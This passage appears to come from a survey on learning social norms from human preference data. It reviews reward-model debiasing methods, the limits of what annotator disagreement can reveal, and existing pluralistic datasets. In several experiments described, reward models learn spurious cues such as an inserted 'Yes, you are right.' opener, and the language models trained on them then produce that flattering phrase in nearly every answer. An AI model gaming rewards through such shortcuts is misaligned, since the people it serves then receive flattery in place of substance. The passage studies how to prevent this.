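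Another approach is to train on all the data but give some examples more weight. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to learn the weights from a small, trusted target set. The method estimates how slightly increasing each training example's weight would change the trained model's error on that set, then adjusts the weights accordingly. The researchers trained on about 155,000 human comparisons and used a target set of science, mathematics and coding questions. Compared with equal weights, the learned weights reduced the error measure on new questions of that kind by 15%. Mixtures of human and synthetic labels also worked better than either alone.

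The weights favour training data that improve performance on the target set. If that set consists of experts' judgments of experts' questions, there is no reason to expect the weighting to break the link between who asks and who judges, which it may even strengthen. A designer looking for shared norms could fill the target set with rare combinations, such as patients' judgments of specialist answers. Driss and colleagues didn't test this, and it would still require enough relevant examples in the training data.

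## Edited response pairs as controlled variation

If a combination of features is missing from the data, a designer can create it by changing one attribute of a response and keeping the rest fixed. The designer then records whether the judgment should change.

Suppose someone asks whether cooked rice is safe to eat after a night on the kitchen counter. The original answer is "No, throw it away. Reheating won't destroy the toxins."

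| Edit | New answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: reverses the advice | "Yes, if you reheat it thoroughly." | Original is better |
| Spurious: adds a polite opening | "Thank you for asking! No, throw it away. Reheating won't destroy the toxins." | Tie |

A causal edit changes something that affects people's approval, while a spurious edit changes something that doesn't. A tie label indicates to the learner that both versions deserve the same score.

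To see what the edits add, suppose a response's score is $a$ points for being correct plus $b$ points for a polite opening. In the collected data, every correct answer is polite, every wrong one is blunt, and annotators choose the correct answer 88% of the time. This shows only that $a + b = 2$. If annotators also choose the original over the causal edit 88% of the time, then $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, because the two answers are equally polite. A tie label on the second pair gives the same result by setting $b$ to zero.

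For a pair whose scores differ by $\Delta$, the usual training loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big], \qquad \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

The loss on a tied pair is 0.69 when the two responses have equal scores and 1.13 when their scores differ by 2. A tie has the same effect as an annotator casting half a vote for each response.

The designer can run an experiment in which people label the edited pairs, or can assign the labels by assumption. Most current methods do the latter.

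### CROME: a language model writes the edits

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, automate the process with a method called CROME. They started from about 60,000 comparisons in UltraFeedback and had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, write new pairs:

1. For each question, Gemini names five attributes that matter in an answer and gives them weights that add up to 1. When a user asked for a table of two causes of global warming, it chose accuracy (0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1). It also lists what raises or lowers each one.
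2. Gemini rewrites the rejected answer to improve one attribute at a time, and the chosen answer to make one attribute worse. In each new pair, the label favours the better version. For example, the less accurate table explains that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter".
3. A language model checks whether each edit changed the intended attribute and nothing else.
4. The researchers attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them as ties. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so neither should gain anything from its length or its bullet points.
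5. A reward model trained only on the original data scores the new pairs, and the researchers keep those it gets wrong or is unsure about. The final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original.

Nobody has to list the spurious features in advance. The table shows the accuracy of reward models built on the language model Gemma-2-9B. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, and reWordBench contains the same items with changes such as paraphrases and typos. RRM is an earlier method that also adds pairs made from answers to other prompts.

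| | UltraFeedback | RewardBench | RewardBench, safety only | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 74.6% | 81.2% | 77.5% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 74.7% | 64.7% |
| CROME | 74.0% | 87.8% | 87.1% | 72.7% |

CROME has a clear advantage on data from outside the training source, but none on new data from the training source, where shortcuts still work. On the harder chat questions, however, a model built on Qwen2.5-7B scored lower with CROME (61.7%) than with RRM (64.8%).

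A version trained without ties did worse on both benchmarks than every version trained with them. Ties with unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. On reWordBench, it was better to rewrite the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping its own style, and label the two as a tie.

The gains also depend on which model writes the edits. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with the open model Gemma-3-27B, their method's lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 points on reWordBench.

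They also prove that, under idealised conditions, the error in the learned reward grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious features. The proof assumes that editing a relevant attribute never changes a spurious one. In practice it often does, since making an answer clearer often makes it longer, which is one reason they give for adding the ties.

Labeling two answers as tied when they are paired with an unrelated question is a poor fit for learning norms. Suppose one answer insults the user and the other doesn't. If the question is about the capital of Peru and neither answer addresses it, both are useless, so the method labels them as a tie. But people would still object to the insult, because a norm against insults holds whatever the question. CROME's higher safety score on RewardBench doesn't show whether these tie labels do any harm, because RewardBench tests each pair of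 answers with the question they were written for.

### Penalising a named feature

Some attributes are hard to edit. It isn't obvious, for example, what a 100-word answer would have looked like at 50 words. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, therefore work without edited pairs. Their goal is counterfactual invariance, which means that the reward would be the same if only the spurious factor had been different:

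$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

Here $T(z)$ is the prompt and response as they would be if the spurious factor, such as length, had the value $z$. The researchers observe only one version of each response, so they sort responses into bins by length and penalise differences between the bins' reward distributions.

Equal reward distributions across length bins don't guarantee that a reward model is invariant to length. A model that favours long answers to science questions and short answers to requests for jokes can have the same distribution of rewards in every bin. The penalty can also be high for a good reward model. If 80% of long answers and 20% of short ones are correct, a model that gives 1 point for correctness and ignores length averages 0.8 on long answers and 0.2 on short ones. A second version of the method avoids this by comparing bins separately for chosen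 and rejected responses.

In one test, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones. They then used each reward model to train a language model and sampled 50 answers per question. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 93% of questions. This fell to 63% with the basic penalty and 20% with the second version. In another experiment, models classified film reviews as positive or negative. For reviews that mentioned music, however, the second version reduced accuracy from 74% to 56%, while the basic penalty raised it to 88%.

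### Choosing which ties to use

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) start from a large pool of ties and ask which are worth training on. They use direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. A response's score is based on how much training has raised its probability.

A tie teaches the model nothing if the model already gives both versions the same score. Let $m$ be the difference between the two scores. If the spurious differences between responses follow a suitable bell curve, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to

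$$m \tanh(m/2)$$

A tie with a difference of 3 is therefore worth about 22 times as much as one with a difference of 0.5. The designer can score all the candidates and keep those with the largest differences.

In one experiment, a small language model learned from 5,000 comparisons to recommend hotels. The better hotel depended on price, distance and star rating, plus some random variation, but better hotels usually also had newer buildings and larger lobbies. The researchers tested the model on hotels where this correlation was reversed. It was right 30.5% of the time without ties, 74.6% with 500 random ties and 92.1% with the 500 ties that had the largest score differences. Using all 2,000 candidate ties raised this only to 95.3%.

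A second experiment, which added blue diamond emojis mostly to safe replies, showed that better accuracy doesn't prove a model has stopped using a feature. Training an existing model further with all the ties raised its accuracy from 71% to 82% on data where the diamonds carried no information, but its average squared score difference between versions with and without diamonds also rose, from 20.7 to 24.7. Retraining from the original language model with the same ties reduced the average squared difference to 0.7. A designer should therefore measure score differences on edited pairs that weren't used in training.

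The theory requires the two responses in a tie to have the same relevant content, so it doesn't cover ties made from answers to other prompts. Moya and colleagues also leave open how to construct useful ties when nobody knows which attribute is spurious.

### Recovering the relevant factors from data

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) try to separate the relevant factors from the spurious ones without editing responses. They assume that a text reflects hidden factors of both kinds, and prove that the relevant ones can be identified, up to an invertible transformation, in two situations.

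In the first, the data include a stand-in for the spurious factor, such as response length. The stand-in must take at least two values, and changing it must affect the frequency of every pattern involving the spurious factors. The theorem counts a factor as relevant only if it is statistically independent of the stand-in. So if careful answers tend to be longer, carefulness counts as spurious.

The second situation requires varied annotators but no stand-in. Suppose one annotator's judgments depend on factors 1 to 4 and another's on factors 3 to 5. The relevant factors are the ones they share, 3 and 4. For the guarantee to hold, each annotator's reward must be a weighted sum of factors. The weights must vary across annotators in as many independent directions as there are factors, which requires at least that many annotators. The texts must also vary in that many independent directions. Every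 annotator must use every relevant factor, and no spurious factor may influence all annotators.

The last two conditions are hard to meet when learning norms. One annotator who doesn't care about broken promises is enough to remove promise-keeping from the shared factors. If every annotator likes confident answers, the method can't distinguish this bias from a norm. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that both conditions are necessary.

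Their experiments cover only the first situation. With "Yes, you are right." as the spurious phrase, their method was 63% accurate in the least favourable test, compared with 54% for Wang and colleagues' penalty and 47% for an ordinary reward model.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's internal summary of each response into two parts. One part is used to predict the annotators' choices. A second network tries to predict the same choices from the other part, and the model is trained to make that network fail. This method needs neither a stand-in nor a list of spurious features, but it counts a feature as relevant if it predicts the labels. In the message-board archives, formal tone predicted approval better than consent did, so the method would tend to keep tone in the relevant part.

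The method did better than this suggests in a test where the researchers added a stock opening to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses. When the opening no longer indicated the better response, the method's accuracy was 1.7 points lower than when trained on clean data, compared with a drop of 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model. The method also limits how much information the relevant part can hold, which may have helped. But the objective alone gives no reason to discard the opening, because it predicted the training labels.

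### Who decides what is irrelevant

Except for the version with varied annotators, these methods rely on the designer, a language model or the existing labels to decide what is irrelevant. A blue diamond is an easy case, because hardly anyone thinks it makes a reply safer. Length is harder, because a long answer may be padded or thorough. Yang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models trained on mathematics gave longer solutions lower scores, the opposite of the usual bias.

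Politeness, formality and deference are harder still, because they may be a bias in one community and a norm in another. Suppose 85 of 100 annotators in one town prefer an answer that addresses an older user respectfully over a blunt one with the same content. A designer who regards deference as spurious adds 100 ties between such answers. The best-fitting preference for the respectful version falls from 85% to 67.5%, because each tie adds half a vote to each side. With 900 ties it falls to 53.5%. By adding these ties, the designer has decided whether deference counts as a norm in the town, which the data were meant to show.

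The published experiments contain similar decisions. Moya and colleagues' hotel task treats a building's age as irrelevant, although some travellers do care about it. Wang and colleagues tested whether a patient's race, gender or age affects a model's advice on who should get priority for a kidney transplant, and counted any effect as discrimination. Few people would defend using race, but many think age matters. A footnote in Wang and colleagues' paper defines the "true" causality that the method learns as "the user's belief about what is true".

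Srivastava and colleagues list formatting and politeness as examples of spurious attributes. But when a user had asked for a table, Gemini's rubric gave format a weight of 0.15. That is reasonable, and it shows that the relevance of format depends on the task. The same premise affects part of their evaluation, in which GPT-4 was told to focus on content rather than style, length or politeness, unless these affected clarity or usefulness. When each reward model picked the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred CROME's choice 45% of the time and the ordinary model's 22% of the time.

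The designer can show the edited pairs to people from each community, give them the option to answer that the difference doesn't matter, and use tie labels only where people agree that it doesn't. Moya and colleagues' ranking could help the designer choose the pairs, because a large score difference shows that the model has learned to rely on the edited attribute, and people can then say whether it should.

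### Edits that change too much

Even if everyone agrees on what is irrelevant, the edits themselves may be faulty. To make the global warming answer less concise, Gemini added repetition but also opened with "Sure, I can definitely help you with that!" The label favours the original, so the learner may conclude that warm openings are bad. To make the answer less clear, Gemini deleted the explanation of how the gases warm the planet, which also made it less complete. The automated check passed both edits. (It did reject an attempt to make the other answer more concise.)

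*RATE* (2024), a method for measuring how much an attribute affects a reward model's scores, addresses this problem by comparing a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, so that both texts contain the changes the language model makes whenever it rewrites. Suppose a blunt answer scores 5, a polite rewrite scores 7, and a second rewrite that makes it blunt again scores 6. Comparing the two rewrites gives politeness a value of 1 point. Comparing the polite rewrite with the original would give 2, because it would also count the point that rewriting alone added, perhaps by tidying the grammar. The method removes the effect of changes that the model makes in every rewrite, but not of changes that always accompany the attribute. If the model lengthens every answer it makes polite and shortens every answer it makes blunt, the estimate still includes the effect of length.

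Rule-based edits are safer where they are possible, because a program can delete blue diamonds, for example, without changing anything else. But no simple rule makes an answer more respectful.

### When a language model supplies the norm

CROME's training data may contain no human judgments, since UltraFeedback's scores come from GPT-4. Gemini then determines which attributes matter and writes the edits. If Gemini treats disclaimers as part of a respectful answer, its "more respectful" versions will include them, and the labels will reward them. A check by a language model that treats disclaimers the same way won't catch this. Using a different model for the check may help, but models trained on similar text may make the same association.

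A better safeguard is to have people from the communities concerned write or correct each attribute's description, then judge a random sample of the edited pairs without seeing the labels. If they often disagree with the labels, the designer should discard that attribute's edits or collect human labels for all of them.

Learning norms also requires a different rubric design. CROME prompts for attributes that depend largely on the question, so a standard that applies to every question may never be among the top five. The rubric for the global warming table, for example, doesn't include respect for the reader. A designer looking for norms should choose one attribute, such as truthfulness, and edit it in answers to many kinds of request, as with the job references and bedtime stories.

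## What the form of the question lets disagreement reveal

Suppose 100 annotators compare two job references for a former employee who was often late. One mentions the lateness and the other leaves it out, and 50 annotators choose each. Perhaps everyone is torn and might choose differently tomorrow. Perhaps half firmly believe a reference should be complete, and the other half that it should be kind. Or perhaps they all think which is better depends on the job, would rather not choose, and click at random because the form requires an answer.

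Depending on why annotators disagree, a designer would want to average out noise, take account of two camps, or rewrite the question. But Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices can't reveal the reason, however many annotators take part.

### Three quantities behind one percentage

In their model, each annotator has a stable type, which covers anything lasting about the person that affects the answer. Choosing the complete reference counts as +1 and choosing the kind one as −1. A response that isn't a choice, such as a tie or a refusal, counts as 0. Let $m(z)$ be the average response of someone of type $z$, and $a(z)$ the chance that this person gives a non-answer. Someone who chooses the complete reference 80% of the time and the kind one 20% of the time has an $m$ of 0.6. Three quantities then describe the population:

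- The overall preference is $\mu = \mathbb{E}[m(Z)]$, the average over everyone.
- Persistent disagreement is $\tau = \mathrm{Var}(m(Z))$, the variation between people that remains after each person's momentary noise averages out.
- The share of non-answers is $\alpha = \mathbb{E}[a(Z)]$.

If the form forces a choice, the model assumes that people who would rather decline toss a fair coin. The share who choose the complete reference is then $(1+\mu)/2$, whatever the other two quantities are. The data identify $\mu$ but allow every combination that satisfies

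$$0 \le \alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

For an even split, $\mu$ is 0 and the possibilities form a triangle. Its corners are the three explanations above: everyone is torn ($\tau=\alpha=0$), two camps are certain ($\tau=1$), or everyone would decline ($\alpha=1$).

A lopsided result narrows the range of possible disagreement, but the range is still wide. If 70% choose the complete reference, $\mu$ is 0.4. Everyone might choose it 70% of the time, which gives a $\tau$ of 0. Or 70% of people might always choose it and 30% never, which gives a $\tau$ of 0.84. Or only 40% might have a preference, all for the complete reference, while the other 60% choose each option half the time.

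People with no preference may not split their votes evenly. Suppose 40% prefer the complete reference, 40% prefer the kind one, and 20% have no preference and click whichever comes first. If the complete reference always comes first, it gets 60% of the votes, so the data misstate even the overall preference. Randomising the order fixes this, but it wouldn't help if undecided people chose the longer answer.

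### Asking twice, and letting people decline

One remedy is to ask some people the same question twice. If a person's two answers are independent given their type, they differ with probability $(1-m^2)/2$. Answers from two different people differ with probability $(1-\mu^2)/2$. Averaging the first expression over everyone and subtracting it from the second gives

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m^2]-\mu^2}{2} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

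where $D$ is the rate of disagreement. If different people disagree 40% of the time and the same person disagrees with themselves 10% of the time, persistent disagreement is 2 × 0.30 = 0.60.

Those two rates would arise if three quarters of annotators favoured the complete reference, a quarter favoured the kind one, and everyone chose the one they favoured 95% of the time. They would also arise if 62% always chose the complete reference, 18% always chose the kind one, and 20% had no preference and chose at random. The share without a preference could be anything up to 20%. It can't be higher, because annotators who choose at random contradict themselves half the time.

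The other remedy, an option to decline, distinguishes the two populations, since nobody in the first would use it and 20% of the second would. On its own, though, it doesn't reveal persistent disagreement, as the three explanations for an even split show.

| | Forced choice | Same person asked twice | Option to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is torn | 50–50 | Answers differ half the time | Nobody declines |
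| Two camps are certain | 50–50 | Answers never differ | Nobody declines |
| Everyone would rather not choose | 50–50 | Answers differ half the time | Everyone declines |

Saravanan and colleagues tested this on 360 simulated questions. A third had little of either kind of disagreement, a third had high persistent disagreement, and a third had many non-answers. All three groups had the same overall preferences. With only 512 forced choices per question, a program could do no better than guess which group a question belonged to. Adding repeats let it identify the questions that divided people, but it still couldn't tell the other two groups apart. Adding an option to decline let it identify the questions with many non-answers, but not those that divided people. With both, it reliably sorted all three groups. The simulated annotators followed the model's assumptions exactly, so the test checks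 the mathematics but doesn't show how real people answer.

The number of annotators needed per question depends on what the designer wants to know. If 100 people answer one question twice and contradict themselves 10% of the time, the standard error of that rate is 3 percentage points, which adds about 0.06 to the uncertainty in $\tau$. Few preference datasets have 100 annotators for each comparison. Estimating average persistent disagreement over many questions requires only two people per question, if one of them answers twice, but it won't show which questions divide people.

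A single button for declining to choose also mixes different reasons for declining. Saravanan and colleagues prove that it reveals only the total number of non-answers, and that distinguishing "equally good" from "can't compare" requires a separate button for each. A designer trying to identify norms might add a "both unacceptable" button, since a forced comparison hides a violation that both responses share.

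### People remember what they answered

The weak point is the assumption that a person's second answer is independent of the first. Suppose everyone is evenly torn, but 80% of second answers repeat the first from memory. The same person's answers then differ only 10% of the time, while different people's answers differ 50% of the time. The formula gives a persistent disagreement of 0.80, although the true value is 0.

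Memory could also explain some or all of the 0.60. If half the second answers came from memory, fresh answers would have differed 20% of the time, and $\tau$ would be 0.40. If three quarters did, $\tau$ would be 0. The estimate can also be too low, because someone who sincerely changes their mind between the two occasions looks the same as someone who was torn all along.

A designer can reduce the problem by waiting a few weeks before repeating a question, asking many other questions in between and swapping the order of the responses. Swapping matters even if the order is already random across people, because people who always click the left-hand answer would otherwise pick the same response both times and look like two groups with firm, opposing preferences. Both rates of disagreement should also come from the same group, since the people who return for a second session may be unusually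 careful.

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) avoid exact repeats by using pairs of different questions that the same person answered. They train a model to predict how likely one person is to give a particular pair of answers, then apply it to a question paired with itself. This yields the variance of people's choice probabilities, which is $\tau/4$. The estimate relies on the model extrapolating correctly from pairs of different questions to pairs of identical ones.

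### What an anonymous average hides

Siththaranjan and colleagues, in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model. This includes the annotator's objective, discussed earlier, as well as their identity and mood. They prove that a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen responses combines these contexts by ranking responses according to their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives.

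The ranking a reward model learns from comparisons can differ from the ranking by average benefit. In their example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most users come from wealthy families. Information about grants for poorer students is worth 10 points to the 20% of users who need it and −1 point to the other 80%, who find it annoying. Its average benefit is 1.2 points, but answers that include it lose 80% of comparisons with answers that leave it out, so the reward model gives it a low score.

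Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons can't identify the ranking by average reward, even if each person's choices follow a standard model such as Bradley–Terry. For example, suppose three quarters of annotators mildly prefer response A and choose it 65% of the time, while a quarter strongly prefer B and choose A only 5% of the time. The vote is then 50–50. Under Bradley–Terry, the mild preference is a reward gap of 0.62 and the strong one a gap of 2.94, so the average reward favours B by 0.27. If the groups' preferences were reversed, the average would favour A by the same amount, and the vote would still be 50–50.

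Borda count can also suggest a consensus that hardly anyone holds. In another of their examples, one group strongly prefers long summaries, a second strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium-length summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. A learner might mistake medium length for a shared standard when it is only the least divisive option.

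The ranking also depends on the mix of alternatives. When one response's share of the alternatives rose from 2% to 4%, the ranking of the other two reversed. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in American opinion surveys and found that changing the mix could change the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the ranking would still reflect the designer's choice of alternatives.

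If the designer knows everyone's type and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, unanimous answers alone identify the average reward gap between two options. Suppose there are two equally common types, one that chooses A 65% of the time and one that chooses it 5% of the time, and one person of each type is asked. Both choose A in about 3% of cases and both choose B in about 33%. The logarithm of the ratio between these two (unrounded) rates is −2.33, which equals the sum of the two types' reward gaps, or twice their average. In a simulation with three types of annotator who preferred different lengths, a reward model trained on unanimous answers agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training.

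But unanimous answers are misleading if a designer treats them as evidence of consensus. In the example with two types, 91% of unanimous pairs favour B, although half the population mildly prefers A. Discarding every item on which annotators disagree will produce a dataset that seems to show a shared standard.

Knowing who gave each answer doesn't help if people answer strategically. Suppose three of five annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, A, C. Averaged over its two comparisons, A is preferred 80% of the time and B 70%. If the two who prefer B falsely rank A last, A's average falls to 60% and B wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have an incentive to do this. Asking annotators the same question twice won't expose the false ranking, since they can repeat it.

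### Ranking more than two responses

The number of responses people are asked to compare also matters. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue that pairwise choices alone are sometimes not enough to separate groups with different preferences when no one recorded who belonged to which group. They recommend collecting richer answers, such as rankings of three responses.

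Asking each person to rank three responses can reveal differences that pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose half the people in one town rank the responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In a second town, half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Every pairwise comparison splits 50–50 in both towns, but the full rankings show that everyone puts B in the middle in the first town and A in the middle in the second.

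Repeats are still needed with rankings. If all six possible rankings are equally common, there may be six camps, or everyone may be ranking at random. Saravanan and colleagues therefore see the two approaches as complementary. Repeats show whether disagreement is persistent, and rankings can then help show what the camps want.

### Judging the outcome or the decision

Even one person's comparisons can be ambiguous, because the designer has to assume what the person is judging. This matters most when annotators compare recordings of behaviour. Most methods assume that people prefer the recording with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards it contains. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret instead:

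$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \big]$$

Here $V^*(s_t)$ is the value of acting as well as possible from state $s_t$, and $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the value of taking action $a_t$ first and acting as well as possible afterwards. The best available action has zero regret, even if it turns out badly.

Suppose someone carries all the plates at once. Half the time this works and gains $g$ points, and half the time plates break and the person loses 10 points. Making two trips scores 0, so the gamble is worth taking only if $g$ is above 10. Annotators who consistently judge by partial return rank the lucky gamble first, the two trips second and the unlucky gamble last, whether $g$ is 9 or 11, so their answers can't show whether the gamble was wise. Annotators who judge by regret prefer the two trips to the gamble if $g$ is 9, and the gamble to the two trips if $g$ is 11,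 whether or not the plates break.

Knox and colleagues prove that when people compare recordings by regret, unlimited comparisons identify the best behaviour. Comparisons by partial return don't guarantee this, whether or not annotators are consistent. Adding a constant to every step's reward never changes a partial-return comparison between recordings of equal length, but it can make a driver prefer crashing to driving on, as with GRID. If each recording contains only one step, the comparisons also contain no information about how much people discount the future.

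To find out which model describes people better, the researchers taught 50 participants the rules and rewards of a delivery game and collected 1,812 comparisons of short drives. The regret model predicted these comparisons better, with an average error of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The game involved no luck, so the result doesn't show how people judge a reckless decision that happens to turn out well.

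The proof is also limited to identifying the best behaviour in the setting observed, and the lamp example showed that two different rewards can share the same best behaviour. In one minute, the lamp is on and the flatmate presses the switch. In another, it is off and the flatmate leaves it alone. Both decisions are right whether the flatmate wants darkness or follows a rule about the switch, so comparing regret can't separate the two rewards. Comparing partial return separates them, because a flatmate who wants darkness loses 4 points in the minute with the lamp on and would prefer the other minute 98% of the time, while one who follows the rule would be indifferent.

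A designer may therefore want to ask both "Which went better?" and "Which was the better decision?". Many norms concern decisions. For example, people blame a careless driver even if the driver gets home safely. But annotators can only judge regret if they know what the best decision was. An annotator who doesn't realise how slippery the plates are may approve of a reckless decision even if they care about the plates as much as other annotators do.

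### Training annotators to fit a model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get people to fit the model rather than changing the model. They used a similar delivery game, again taught participants the rewards first, and randomly assigned them to different versions of the task.

| What the researchers changed | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
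|---|---|---|
| Displayed each path's total reward or regret | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | Yes | Yes |
| Taught them in one game, tested them in another | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | Yes, but small | Too small to rule out chance |

The version with displayed numbers had about 40 people per group, and the others had only 9 or 10. Participants who learned to calculate regret in one game and then had to learn a second one reported more difficulty concentrating, which may explain why the training didn't carry over to the second game. The untrained group was also fairly close to the regret model.

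The researchers reworded "Which path do you prefer?" as "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game that involved chance, they also tried "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about expected outcomes, but this unintentionally shifted answers significantly towards regret. A designer should therefore test a new wording before relying on it.

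Getting people to answer as the preference model assumes usually led to better learned rewards, but not always. Participants taught to calculate partial return followed it closely, but the rewards learned from their answers were worse than those learned from the untrained group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problems of partial return, which annotators can't fix by following the model more closely.

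This kind of training could teach people what to value instead of measuring what they already value. In the delivery game, the researchers set the rewards, so they could check whether training helped people express those rewards. Nobody has a comparable set of correct answers for norms. Explaining that "better" refers to the decision and not to luck clarifies the question. But having annotators practise on examples and correcting their answers, as in this training, would teach them the designer's view of what a careful person does.

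Annotators may also try to teach the system. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgment to instil norms they considered desirable. This distorts data meant to measure people's tastes, but it may be useful for identifying norms, because the answers reflect what people think others should do. The designer should at least record what annotators believed their answers were for.

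To check whether training has taught annotators a norm, the designer can train a random half of them and, some weeks later, ask both halves whether they would object to conduct that the training didn't cover. If the trained half objects to different things than the untrained half, the training has probably changed their standards as well as their understanding of the question.

### Low persistent disagreement and shared norms

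Training can also reduce persistent disagreement. Suppose different people disagreed 40% of the time before training and 12% after it, while people contradicted their own earlier answers 10% of the time both before and after. Persistent disagreement would fall from 0.60 to 0.04. People may have already shared a norm and only read the question differently before training, or they may now be repeating the instructions.

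Without any training, a low $\tau$ means only that people's stable tendencies are similar. If answers split 50–50, a low $\tau$ can mean that everyone feels the same conflict between completeness and kindness, which may both be norms, or that nobody wanted to choose. A low $\tau$ is evidence that people agree on one side only if the overall preference is also large and there are few non-answers.

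Even then, $\tau$ has to be judged against its largest possible value. Suppose 95% of answers favour keeping a promise. If everyone holds this view but slips 5% of the time, $\tau$ is 0. If 5% of people firmly reject it, $\tau$ is 0.19, the maximum for that split. In their simulations, Saravanan and colleagues treated anything up to 0.15 as noise. By that threshold, a firm minority of 3%, which gives a $\tau$ of 0.12, would count as slips. A designer who wants to know whether a small group rejects a norm needs a lower threshold and many more repeats.

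Firm agreement can also come from a shared preference, such as chess players' liking for chess, so the designer still has to ask whether people would object if someone chose differently.

Annotators can disagree widely and persistently and still share a norm. They may all believe that a reference shouldn't mislead an employer, but disagree about whether leaving out the lateness is misleading. Half may picture a job with flexible hours, and the other half a job opening a shop at seven. They would keep giving the same conflicting answers until someone told them which job it was.

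## What existing datasets show to be shared

Companies and universities have published large collections of people's judgments about language models. These collections can show that people share a judgment only if several people judged the same items. It also helps if the designers recorded who gave which answer.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares its own dataset, Community Alignment, with two of the best-known collections, HH-RLHF and PRISM. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes chatbot conversations that a large panel rated for safety. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) collects people's judgments of how harmful various requests to an AI system are. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to turn answers to an international values survey into pairs of responses. *Rushes* (Xu, Leandro and colleagues,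 2026) records what players wanted to happen next in interactive stories.

| | Who judged | What they judged | People per item | Answers linked to a person | Countries and languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 annotators | 169,352 pairs of replies | 1 | No | English |
| PRISM | 1,500 crowdworkers | Answers to their own prompts | 1 | Yes | 75 countries, 99% English |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 paid annotators | Sets of four answers | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts | Yes | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India; 66% not in English |
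| DICES-350 | 123 raters, 19 of them later excluded | Safety of 350 conversations | 123 | Yes | US |
| PluriHarms | 100 online participants | Harmfulness of 150 requests | 100 | Yes | English |
| PLURAL | 2,000 survey respondents | Survey questions, later turned into about 500,000 pairs | Up to 2,000 per question, 1 per pair | Yes | 20 countries, pairs in English |
| Rushes | 8,167 Xbox users | Next step in a story | Varies | Yes | English |

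HH-RLHF can't show whether two people agree, because only one person judged each item and the dataset doesn't identify that person. PRISM identifies its participants, but they wrote their own prompts instead of judging a shared set. DICES-350 and PluriHarms are fully crossed, meaning every participant judged every item, but each covers a single kind of task. Community Alignment is partly crossed and covers many topics. None of the seven datasets has the same people applying one standard, such as honesty, to shared items from several kinds of task.

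### Answers that are too alike

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If people are asked to choose among four replies and all four are secular, everyone will choose a secular reply, and the data will seem to show a consensus.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose between a default answer and three others that the researchers had selected to reflect different values. Choices varied widely within every country. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models, and the models' English answers nearly always leaned towards secular values and self-expression. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one reflected traditional values only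 15% of the time. Asking for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%, and the researchers used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset.

The survey is the strongest evidence here about people in general, because everyone chose between translations of the same answers. But its summary scores can make people look more alike than they are. A secular choice counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional one as 0, and most people's averages were near 0.5. A person could average 0.5 by always choosing the balanced answer, or by choosing the secular answer half the time and the traditional one the other half.

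### Finding out what the votes reward

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a method, WIMHF, that looks for the features people vote for without a list of features drawn up in advance:

1. A language model turns each response into a long list of numbers. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to describe the difference between two responses using 32 features, of which about four are active for any one pair.
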